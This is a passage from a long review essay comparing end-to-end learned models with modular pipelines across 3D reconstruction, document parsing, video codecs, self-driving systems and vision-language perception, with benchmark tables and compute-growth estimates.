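|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, May 2026 | 45.6 | 13.2 | 53.0 |
| Aung and colleagues, July 2026 | 48.2 | 15.5 | 61.0 |
| Weber and colleagues, November 2026 | 64.5 | 8.4 | 44.4 |

The "classical" systems in these tests can include learned parts. The two that scored 48.2 and 64.5 both use LoMa, a learned method for finding and matching keypoints. The ranking also depends on the threshold. On LaMAR, Weber and colleagues found that the network Depth Anything 3 scored 79.7 at 20°, compared with 67.9 for the best classical system. At 1°, the best classical system scored 28.0, compared with 8.5 for the best network.

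A broader test, *SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), compared 52 models on five tasks, and VGGT-Ω ranked first overall. For camera positions, the best score at 5° was 61 on public datasets but 27 on large new scenes that the team recorded. The median model's score fell from 50 to 4. The new recordings include steeply tilted views and larger gaps between frames than usual, so the drop shows how much the networks still depend on familiar kinds of pictures. The test included no classical pipeline, so it doesn't show whether COLMAP would have done better.

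Researchers have mostly responded by replacing the middle of the chain and keeping bundle adjustment. *VGGT-μ* (2026) uses a network to place all the cameras, then refines their placement with the same matches as GLOMAP. On five landmark collections, it scored 56.2 at 1° and took 81 seconds, compared with 55.6 and 358 seconds for GLOMAP. *Kosmo-GFM* (2026), a company's report on its own system, describes a similar combination that was more accurate than GLUEMAP on 34 scenes and took 14 hours to process them all, compared with 70 for GLUEMAP.

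Using fewer keypoints can also speed up the classical pipeline without a network. In *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis*, Meza, Oswald and Sattler (2026) got good camera positions in one or two minutes per scene with as few as 256 keypoints per photograph, compared with the maximum of 8,192 that COLMAP normally uses. Starting with a network's estimate and refining it with classical methods still gave the best balance of speed and quality.

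*Deep Bundle Adjustment* (2026) replaces even the refinement stage with a learned one. It beat COLMAP on short video clips at a threshold of 30°, but that threshold is too loose to show much about precision, which is why people use bundle adjustment.

### Reading documents

Document-reading software turns an image of a page into text, tables and formulas in the right order. The traditional pipeline finds the regions of the page, sorts them into reading order and sends each to a specialised recogniser. An end-to-end model takes the whole page and generates the output directly.

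OmniDocBench (Linke Ouyang and colleagues, December 2024), now the usual test of document parsing, measures error as the share of characters someone would have to change to correct the output. On English pages, the staged system MinerU had an error of 0.150, compared with 0.233 for GPT-4o. On Chinese pages, the general model Qwen2-VL did better, with 0.327 against MinerU's 0.357.

Version 1.5 of the test averages the scores for text, tables and formulas, with a maximum of 100. Developers had reported these results by early 2026:

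| System | Design | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PP-StructureV3 | chain of small specialised models | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | one general model | 88.0 |
| dots.ocr | one specialised model, whole page at once | 88.4 |
| MinerU2.5 | one model used twice, for layout and then for reading | 90.7 |
| HunyuanOCR | one specialised model, whole page at once | 94.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | layout detector, then one reading model | 94.5 |
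| GLM-OCR | layout detector, then one reading model | 94.6 |

The two best systems have two stages, but HunyuanOCR is only half a point behind, which is too little to prove that two-stage systems are more accurate. The older pipeline had more stages and scored much lower. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better reading models, which now handle text, tables and formulas together.

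The remaining division into stages mainly saves computation. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has 2,480 × 3,508 pixels, or about 34,000 patches of 16 × 16. A transformer that compares every patch with every other makes about 1.2 billion comparisons per layer. If a layout detector first cuts the page into 20 equal regions of about 1,700 patches each, the transformer makes 20 × 1,700² ≈ 58 million comparisons per layer, a twentieth as many, and the system can read the regions in parallel. MinerU2.5 similarly finds the layout on a shrunken copy of the page, then reads the regions at full resolution.

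The drawback is early commitment, which also hurts speech cascades. If the detector cuts a table in half, the reader receives two separate pieces with no information that they belong together.

### Compressing images and video

A conventional video codec, a program that compresses and decompresses video, is a long chain of hand-designed steps. It divides each frame into blocks and predicts each block from its neighbours or from earlier frames. It then converts the prediction error into wave patterns, rounds off the less visible ones, and stores the result with shorter codes for more common values. H.266, finished in 2020, is one of the most efficient such standards.

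A learned codec replaces most of these steps with networks that train together to minimise

L = R + λD

R is the number of bits, D is the difference between the original and the restored picture, and λ sets how much quality matters. Rounding would block the training signal, so developers often imitate it during training by adding random noise.

Learned codecs already beat hand-designed ones on quality. Microsoft's DCVC-RT (2025) needed 21% fewer bits on average than the H.266 reference software at the same pixel error. Scaling also improves learned codecs. In 2025 Yuqi Li and colleagues enlarged a learned image codec from 68.5 million to 1 billion parameters. Its loss fell along a power law, and the largest version achieved the best balance of file size and error published at the time.

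Decoding cost is the main obstacle. DCVC-RT decodes 113 high-definition frames per second, but on a data-centre chip that draws hundreds of watts. Thomas Leguay and colleagues noted in 2023 that learned image codecs use up to a million multiplications per pixel. For high-definition video at 24 frames per second, that would be

1,920 × 1,080 × 24 × 1,000,000 ≈ 50 trillion multiplications per second

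Apple rates the neural processor in its 2023 phone chip at a peak of 35 trillion operations per second. A phone plays conventional video on a small dedicated circuit that uses little power. Leguay's team reduced decoding to 2,300 multiplications per pixel by training a tiny decoder for each picture and sending it with the file. Their method still beat H.265, the predecessor of H.266, under several conditions, but training a decoder for each picture makes encoding slow.

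Compression also requires the sender and receiver to compute exactly the same probabilities, because the short codes depend on them. If their chips round a number differently, the receiver can misread one symbol and then everything after it. In 2019 Johannes Ballé and colleagues solved this by having the networks calculate the probabilities with whole numbers.

Adoption is slower still, but that is weak evidence against learned codecs, because a video format is useful only if the viewer's device can play it. Conventional formats have had decades to get into phones, televisions and browsers, while the JPEG committee published JPEG AI, the first international standard for learned image coding, in 2025. Even H.266, a conventional format, has spread slowly despite compressing better than its predecessors.

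### Which of these advantages will last?

The geometry behind bundle adjustment won't become outdated, because it rests on a known law for the path of light into a camera rather than on people's guesses about what matters, as SIFT and parse trees do. A network that learns this law from examples can at best match it. The geometry is also easy to adapt to new equipment. GLUEMAP can't handle fisheye photographs because its network was trained only on photographs from ordinary lenses, whereas bundle adjustment needs only a different lens formula.

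Bundle adjustment also fits Sutton's bitter lesson better than it first appears to, because it is a form of search that uses computation on each new scene. It also checks its answer against the photographs, which a single-pass network does not do. The stages before bundle adjustment are most at risk, and learned matchers, filters and camera estimates are already replacing them.

How long the advantage in precision will matter depends on the use. A network with an error of a few degrees may be good enough for a robot that needs to know which room it is in, but not for a surveyor. Low image resolution is part of the problem. Wang and colleagues trained VGGT-Ω on pictures of about 512 × 512 pixels, while Aung's team used ETH3D photographs of 1,600 × 1,056, which have more than six times as many pixels for locating a keypoint. *HD-VGGT* (2026) adds a separate branch for high-resolution detail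 instead of enlarging the whole transformer, which suggests that this limit can be raised.

Memory limits also look temporary. *VGG-T³* (2026) avoids comparing every image with every other and processes 2,000 images up to 33 times faster, but it loses accuracy, especially when the viewpoints are far apart. More memory alone would not fix the networks' trouble with large collections. On the landmark photographs, π³'s score dropped from 46.2 to 36.6 when the number of images rose from 5 to 25, which is far too few to fill a modern chip's memory. Training on larger groups might help, since even VGGT-Ω was trained on at most 24 frames at a time.

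Conventional codecs may keep their energy advantage for longer. More efficient hardware helps learned decoders, but it also lets designers of conventional codecs add more elaborate predictions, and viewers keep moving to larger pictures, which take more computation to decode. However, a streaming company pays for every bit it sends, so sending 21% fewer bits could justify switching to a learned codec that uses more energy than a conventional one, once phones can decode the video without draining their batteries.

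## Do end-to-end models drive better than modular systems?

A self-driving car acts on what it perceives, and every action changes what its cameras record next. An error that would lower an image test score by a fraction of a point can grow over several seconds and lead to an injury. Partly for this reason, car companies have been slower to give up hand-designed stages than developers of translation and speech recognition software.

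The traditional modular design has five stages. Detection draws a box around each car, pedestrian and cyclist. Tracking links the boxes over time and estimates each object's speed. Prediction estimates where the objects will go in the next few seconds, planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking. Information gets lost between stages. A pedestrian's record might contain only position, heading, speed and size, so a man at the kerb reading his phone produces the same record as one watching for a gap in the traffic.

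In 2016 the chip company Nvidia went to the opposite extreme from a modular system and trained one network to turn camera images directly into steering. The network had about 250,000 parameters and was trained on some 72 hours of human driving. It learned to follow roads without being given lane labels, but it only steered, and a person still had to change lanes and turn onto other roads.

### What the companies have built

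Tesla made the best-known switch from a modular system to an end-to-end model. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), used to combine neural networks for perception with a largely hand-written planner. According to the release notes for version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that some trade-offs are hard to write down as rules but easy to learn from human driving, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly use the empty oncoming lane. He said the network can also output a 3D map of its surroundings or an explanation in words, which helps engineers find faults.

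Wayve, a British company, similarly argued in a 2021 paper that a system that learns from data and doesn't need detailed maps should move easily to new cities. In 2025 the company drove test cars in 90 cities in 90 days, with a person ready to take over. Nvidia now combines the two approaches. In January 2026 it described the system in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end model with a classical safety system running alongside it.

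*Same Building Blocks, Different Machines*, an engineer's survey of the field, sorts learned driving systems into four types:

| Design | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained modules | Stages remain, but the planning error adjusts all of them | UniAD |
| Single network | Camera images go in, and steering, acceleration and braking come out | Tesla's FSD 12 |
| Vision-language model | A model pretrained on text and images produces the path | EMMA |
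| Slow and fast models | A large model proposes a rough path, and a quicker planner refines it | DriveVLM |

A driving model can keep separate modules without running them in sequence. *Same Building Blocks, Different Machines* describes an experiment called PARA-Drive, which removed most of the connections between jointly trained modules. Planning became more robust, and a version that ran the modules in parallel performed as well as the sequential one at 2.77 times the speed.

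Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, has tried several of these designs. *EMMA* (2024) describes a research model that adapts Google's Gemini to driving. It takes in camera images and outputs the planned path, surrounding objects and road layout as text. One model trained on several of these tasks matched or beat models trained on each task alone, so learning to identify objects need not make planning worse. But Waymo's researchers acknowledged that EMMA had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

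Waymo's commercial system is more elaborate. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one encoder quickly combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates a path. The components exchange learned vectors, and training errors flow back through all of them. The model also outputs descriptions of objects and road layout that people and other programs can inspect, and a separate validation layer checks each proposed path.

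In August 2026 Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) endorsed fewer, larger models and said they benefit from the same kind of scaling that improved language models, but it rejected a single "black box" from pixels to steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since a standard based on years of testing favours the company that has tested the longest. It did not publish the comparison behind the conclusion.

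Tesla and Waymo both train their systems end to end, but they disagree about whether the car needs lidar, radar, detailed maps and an independent check.

### Why driving tests can mislead

The cheapest way to test a planner is to show it recorded scenes and measure how far its path departs from the human driver's. In this open-loop test, the car returns to its recorded position before every prediction, so errors cannot build up. On a real road they do. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with its heading off by half a degree drifts sideways by

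15 × sin(0.5°) ≈ 0.13 metres per second

If the car is 2 metres wide and the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the car crosses the line in about six seconds unless the system corrects the drift. A closed-loop test simulates this by moving the car according to the planner's decisions.

A planner can score well on open-loop tests even without camera input. The engineer's survey cites work by Li and colleagues, who removed all camera input from an end-to-end planner called VAD. Its planning score on nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives, barely fell as long as it still received the car's speed and past positions. Most of those scenes show a car going straight at a steady speed, so it's usually a good guess that the car will continue as before.

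In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues won a closed-loop planning competition in simulation with a system built largely on hand-written rules for following a lane and keeping a safe distance. Two years later, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a planner purely by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres. It beat specialised planners on three closed-loop benchmarks, including the one that the rule-based system had led. Sutton would expect this pattern, but it supports learned planning more than end-to-end driving, because both planners received descriptions of the scene instead of camera images.

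### Waymo's scaling study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) tested whether planning also improves predictably with scale. The researchers used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, and trained 84 transformers with 0.9 to 118 million parameters. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, the way a language model predicts words.

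As compute C grew more than 100-fold, the loss fell along a power law towards an error floor, as it does in image recognition. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. At equal compute, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The smaller size suits the limited computer in a car, but it also means that driving needs a lot of data for a model of a given size.

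The team then adapted the models to drive in 30-second simulations. At every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible plans, and a hand-designed rule chose the one that minimised

average distance to the other plans − α × (its progress − average progress)

The first term favours the model's consensus, and the second keeps the car from driving too cautiously. The team adjusted α for each model so that they all drove about equally assertively. The number of failed simulations fell as training compute increased, following a similar curve that also had a floor.

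This is good evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction. But a simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver did, so fewer failures does not necessarily mean fewer collisions. The models also received positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights instead of images, which preserved the old boundary between perception and planning. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that details lost at this boundary, along with repeated data, contribute to the error floor. If they are right, a model that also received learned features from the sensors could reach a lower floor, but they did not train one.

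### The records on the road

By late 2026 the two companies' driverless records differed enormously in size:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million through June 2026 | nearly 2 million from January to September 2026 |
| Sensors | cameras, lidar and radar | cameras |
| Detailed maps | yes | not required, according to Tesla |
| Reported use of remote driving | none in its crash reports | five crashes under remote drivers |

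Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. It had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. It had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate over the same distance. Outside researchers can check the crash list against federal reports.

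The size of the advantage depends partly on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate was 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions were 90% and 65%. The human rates come from police records and are adjusted upward because people do not report about a third of injury crashes, while Waymo must report even trivial contact. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, since human drivers would cause only about three in 271 million miles at the national average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles.

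Tesla's record is much harder to assess. Its supervised system has covered far more miles, but those results reflect the human supervisor as well as the software. *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (The Standard) reports that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis by July 2026. Only about 380,000 of the fleet's miles were unsupervised at that point, and Tesla said there had been "zero notable incidents" during them (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

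In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) used federal crash reports to count 24 driverless Tesla crashes, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. At least one put someone in hospital. The newsletter is critical of Tesla, and its total includes minor bumps. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the new Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, but that the four in driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less.

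Two million miles is too few to rank the companies on injuries. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had one or two injury crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would change its rate a lot. A rate based on all 24 reported crashes isn't comparable with Waymo's injury rate or with police records, because they count different kinds of events.

Even a longer record could not isolate the effect of the architecture. A Waymo car may avoid a cyclist because lidar detected her in the dark, because the map marked a cycle lane, or because the validation layer rejected a bad path. The companies also serve different streets, and Tesla's service often covers only the outskirts of cities. Waymo trains its model end to end too, so its record does not show how a traditional modular system performs. A fair experiment would use the same cars, sensors, maps and roads, and change only the driving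 software.

### Inspectable stages and rare situations

The safety case for inspectable outputs is that another program can check them before the car moves. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs

15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19 metres

to stop. If the model proposes to keep that speed until a stationary lorry is 15 metres ahead, a simple check can reject the path, however confident the model is. The check needs the lorry's position, which steering commands alone do not supply. It may also fail together with the model if both rely on the same sensors and the same faulty list of objects. Waymo calls its validation layer a "hard backstop", but it gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a path or prevents a crash.

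Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that engineers cannot anticipate every situation, but a model trained on enough driving can respond to unfamiliar ones. Waymo partly agrees, which is why it added a vision-language model. In August 2026, it said such a model helps a car interpret, for example, a police officer's hand signals. Three months later, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

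California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November after the company's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so the good results in that comparison cannot offset these failures.

An inspectable system is not always easy to repair, either. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights, even though the legal rule is clear, and the company finished installing a correction in November 2025. A year later, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the installation was finished, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

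These failures weaken the claim that checks and maps handle rare events, but they do not show that Tesla's approach handles them better. Waymo's fleet has driven more than a hundred times as far without a driver as Tesla's, so it has encountered many more rare events. Tesla's cars also get stuck. Motorhead found that in four of the five crashes under a remote driver, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue by itself before the person took control.

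## Which perception errors persist as models grow?

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, make fewer errors on average as they grow. But the average can fall even if models of every size get some of the same questions wrong. Scale alone may not fix these errors, so they matter to the forecast that larger models will keep beating hand-designed pipelines in perception.

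### What larger open models still get wrong

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, followed individual questions through 26 open models from two families, InternVL and QwenVL. The language part of these models has between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions come from four benchmarks of high-resolution images, and the team ran them at several image sizes, from 224 pixels to 8K. It then fitted the share of wrong answers with the formula

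error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

N is the number of parameters in the language part, R is the number of image tokens it receives, and e is the error floor. The formula has the same form as Hoffmann's scaling law, with image tokens in place of training data. It therefore describes how a trained model's error changes when it receives a picture in more detail.

The team fitted perception questions and reasoning questions separately for each benchmark and each of five model series. Most fits had almost no error floor, with values of 0.01 or lower in 72% of the perception fits and 53% of the reasoning fits. However, the floor was at least 0.20, meaning a fifth of answers stayed wrong, in 20% of the perception fits and 33% of the reasoning fits.

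Zhao and colleagues also sorted 19,890 pairs of a question and a model series by their average accuracy across all sizes. About 20% of the pairs had accuracy above 90%, 49% fell between 20% and 90%, and the remaining 31% were below 20%. In the middle group, the probability that the models gave to the right answer rose by 0.239 between the quarter of settings with the least compute and the quarter with the most. In the bottom group, it rose by only 0.014 on average, with 32% of pairs gaining more than 0.05 and 28% losing more than 0.05.

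The skill a question required explained 37% of the variation in the floors, while the type of scene explained only 8%. Reading text and identifying objects had floors near zero in most types of scene. The highest floor, 0.78, was for reasoning about a whole scene in aerial and satellite images.

### Why these floors are not proven limits

Each floor is extrapolated from a handful of model sizes. Only one of the five series reaches 72 billion parameters, and the others stop at 32 or 38 billion. The InternVL models also cut every image into at most 12 tiles. For 70% of the questions, enlarging the image from 224 to 2,048 pixels did not change the number of tiles. The number of image tokens typically varied by a factor of only 1.22, which is too little to show what many more tokens would do.

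Scaling may also help with some questions in the bottom group, since a question that only the largest models answered correctly, and only with the largest images, would average below 20%. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. Blind guessing on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so models that score below 20% are choosing wrong options more often than chance. If the key is wrong, scaling won't help, but the error isn't one of perception.

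The fits also describe each series only as it was trained, and different training can reduce the error without making the model larger. In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, one of the series in Zhao's study. They had larger models write questions and answers about small parts of pictures, shown enlarged. They then trained the small model to answer the same questions from the whole picture, with a box drawn around the relevant part during training only.

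After training on 74,000 such examples, the model's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 91.1% on V\* and from 74.6% to 82.0% on the largest images of HR-Bench, two of the benchmarks that Zhao's team used. The HR-Bench score was slightly higher than the 81.6% of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The kind of data mattered more than the amount. Training on 500,000 examples from another synthetic collection raised the original model's average across 11 tests only from 62.9% to 63.2%, while 10,000 of Wei's examples raised it to 67.4% and all 74,000 to 68.1%.

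This training reduced some other errors much less. The trained model's accuracy on CountQA, a test of counting objects in photographs, rose only from 29.0% to 32.4%, while the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 40.6% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.9%. Its score on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 12.9% to 16.8%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that in one BabyVision comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45%, three-year-olds about 40%, and six-year-olds about 65%.

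### An older failure and its later scores

In 2024 the best vision-language models could answer questions about complicated charts but often couldn't tell whether two lines crossed. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on seven simple tasks. The models had to count the crossings of two lines, judge whether two circles overlapped, name the circled letter in a word, count overlapping or nested shapes, count the rows and columns of a grid, and follow coloured paths on a small subway map. They averaged 58%, compared with 24% for random guessing and the 100% the researchers expected from people.

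Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet scored 45.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released later the same year, scored 77.8%. Accuracy at counting overlapping pentagons rose from 1.9% to 77.7%.

Small open models improved as well. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a list of later scores, gives 40.3% for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and 61.9% for Qwen3-VL with 8 billion, both from 2025. Rahmanzadehgervi (2024), the supplement to the original paper, reports that scaling an earlier open model, LLaVA-OneVision, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters raised its score from 18.8% to 45.9%. If the scores are comparable, Qwen3-VL beat the largest LLaVA-OneVision by 16 points with a ninth as many parameters.

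BLINK, another perception test from 2024, shows a similar trend on visual questions that people can answer almost at a glance. According to Wizwand's *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.7% and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 87.4%, so the error rate roughly halved in one generation.

Nobody has isolated what fixed the 2024 failures, because developers change the training data, the architecture and often the size between versions. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues did find a clue by training simple classifiers on the output of the vision encoder in two small open models. On two of the tasks, the classifiers extracted the right answer at least 99.47% of the time, so the encoder had captured the crossings and overlaps but the language model had failed to use them. Fixing that kind of fault requires better training of the connection between the two parts, which is consistent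 with Wei's results. Longer reasoning did not help at the time. A model that reasoned at length before answering scored 71.6%, compared with 72.8% for a standard one.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

The strongest models of late 2026 answer most simple visual questions correctly, but not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each containing slightly different versions of one task. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, without tools. The same five averaged 86% under a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

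The stricter measure penalises rare errors heavily. The team collected six answers to each question and calculated the probability that four drawn at random would all be right. If one of the six is wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude it, so a single error can cut a family's score to a third.

Errors repeated on the same questions affect fewer families than the same number of scattered errors. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of families. It actually did so in 92.4%, so it must be getting a few questions wrong repeatedly.

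People did not take the stricter test. On one question from each family, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, and a reviewer attributed all their misses to human mistakes rather than unclear questions. The exam therefore shows that people and models find different things hard, not that people are more reliable overall. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%). On the final exam, models averaged 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical and algorithmic ones.

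The scores are hard to generalise because of how the team selected its questions. It kept a question only if at least one of seven trial models got it wrong at least once in four tries. At least three of four people also had to solve the first question in each family. The exam therefore collects known weak spots rather than sampling everyday use, and it puts the seven trial models at a disadvantage. Other collections of questions that people can solve give much lower scores. On the 2,876 visual questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best of eight models scored 65.6% even with three tries at each.

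An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly's study to errors in visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). Only 58% of the questions include a picture, so the mix of questions doesn't fully explain the share of visual errors.

Longer reasoning did little for these errors. With Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families answered correctly all 16 times from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. Newer models brought much larger gains in vision. None of the models below were in the trial panel, and all of them came out between late July and November 2026:

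| Earlier and later model | Mathematics and algorithms, all 16 right | Vision, all 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash → Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.6% → 76.8% | 29.2% → 42.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → Claude Fable 5.2 | 70.8% → 83.3% | 30.5% → 62.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol → GPT-6.2 Sol | 93.3% → 96.0% | 67.9% → 81.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.5% → 98.3% | 73.9% → 90.2% |

Visual errors are therefore the largest remaining group, but they are shrinking quickly. Kelly and colleagues don't report the models' sizes or training data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from scale.

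### Cropping, measuring and running code

A model can also use ordinary software to examine a picture. In the simplest version, the model outputs the coordinates of a region, a program crops and enlarges it, and the vision encoder turns the enlarged crop into new tokens. Suppose a photograph 4,000 pixels wide contains a number plate 80 pixels wide. If the system shrinks the photograph to 1,000 pixels to save computation, the plate is only 20 pixels wide and probably unreadable. A 1,000-pixel-wide crop of the original takes no more computation than the shrunken photograph and keeps the plate at 80 pixels.

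In tests by Wei and colleagues, training made a separate cropping step unnecessary for seeing small details. On their own benchmark, the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answered 37.9% of questions correctly from the whole picture and 63.1% when given only the relevant part. The benefit was smaller when the model had to choose the crop itself. On four other tests, a cropping tool raised its average from 76.5% to 79.1%. The version Wei and colleagues trained scored 81.9% on those tests without any tool and ran about ten times as fast. A trained version with half as many parameters scored 80.6%.

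Some systems write their own programs to measure, match or trace what is in a picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 85 questions that require repeated looking, such as following a rope through a tangle or finding every patch of cloth with a given outline. Three people averaged 96.1% without tools.

| Model | Without tools | Writing and running code | Cost per question with code |
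|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | $2.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | $4.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | $7.63 |

Without tools, Claude Fable 5 did worse than GPT-5.5, but with tools it did better, which suggests that the gain from tools depends on programming skill as well as perception. Code helped most on questions that could be reduced to a clean measurement. The three models scored between 43% and 66% on comparing shapes and patterns. On tracing paths, they solved only 1, 3 and 10 of 25 questions, and none correctly counted the loops in a tangle. They took 12 to 15 minutes per question, while people needed about half a minute.

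One failure shows what went wrong. The picture contained a network of beads joined by strands on a background of cobblestones, and the question was how many enclosed areas the network formed. For a connected network whose strands do not cross, the answer is

areas = strands − beads + 1

The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the right answer was 10. GPT-5.5 wrote a program to pick out the network by colour, but the network blended into the stones, so the program found only 67 strands and 56 beads. The formula was right, but these counts gave an answer of 12, and the model did not detect the error.

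These models predate August 2026, and the later models in Kelly's study may do better. The test also has only five questions for each of its 17 tasks, so it measures the size of the gap better than it ranks the models.

### Has the pipeline come back?

A program of this kind is a pipeline in which one stage separates colours, another finds connected shapes and a third counts them. People designed these methods long before vision-language models existed. The program also has a pipeline's characteristic weakness, because later stages cannot recover a strand that the first stage missed when it reduced the picture to a black-and-white outline.

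But the model, not an engineer, chose and arranged these stages for this picture, and it may write quite different code for the next question. It can also compare the outline with the original picture and start again, which a traditional pipeline can't do unless someone has built in that check. In Zhang's test, the models often accepted outlines that were plainly wrong, so this advantage depends on the perception that the code is supposed to replace.

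Developers can also train this behaviour. Wei and colleagues describe several systems that used reinforcement learning to learn when to crop. Cropping blocks the smooth error signal that ordinary end-to-end training needs, but developers can still adjust the model's choices by rewarding correct final answers. The model learns how to use a hand-designed tool. This is closer to Sutton's position than to a revival of the old pipelines, because the system chooses its operations through search and learning and can use more computation on harder pictures.

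Wei's results suggest that cropping may be a temporary aid, at least for small details. But the team still designed a pipeline to produce the training examples. They used an object-recognition system to propose regions, larger models to write the questions, and a vote among several answers to discard unreliable ones. The pipeline moved from the finished model into the preparation of its data, as the classical pipeline did for some networks that reconstruct 3D scenes.

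Nobody has yet shown that the same approach works for tracing and careful counting. People solve Zhang's questions without writing code, so the tasks do not require it in principle. Until models can do the same, a program that measures the picture is worth the extra effort, particularly where objects stand out clearly from their background.

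## Can compute and data keep growing?

Larger models can keep improving only if developers find the compute and data to train them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. It now doubles every five months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that before 2010, training compute doubled only about every 20 months, in line with improvements in chips.

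### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run and the speed of each chip. For models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter.

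Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run may produce a worse model than a shorter one that began after it. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects the leading developers to reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have multiplied training compute by about 1.4 a year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer, annual compute growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold (5 / 1.4), and compute would grow about 160-fold over four years instead of 625-fold.

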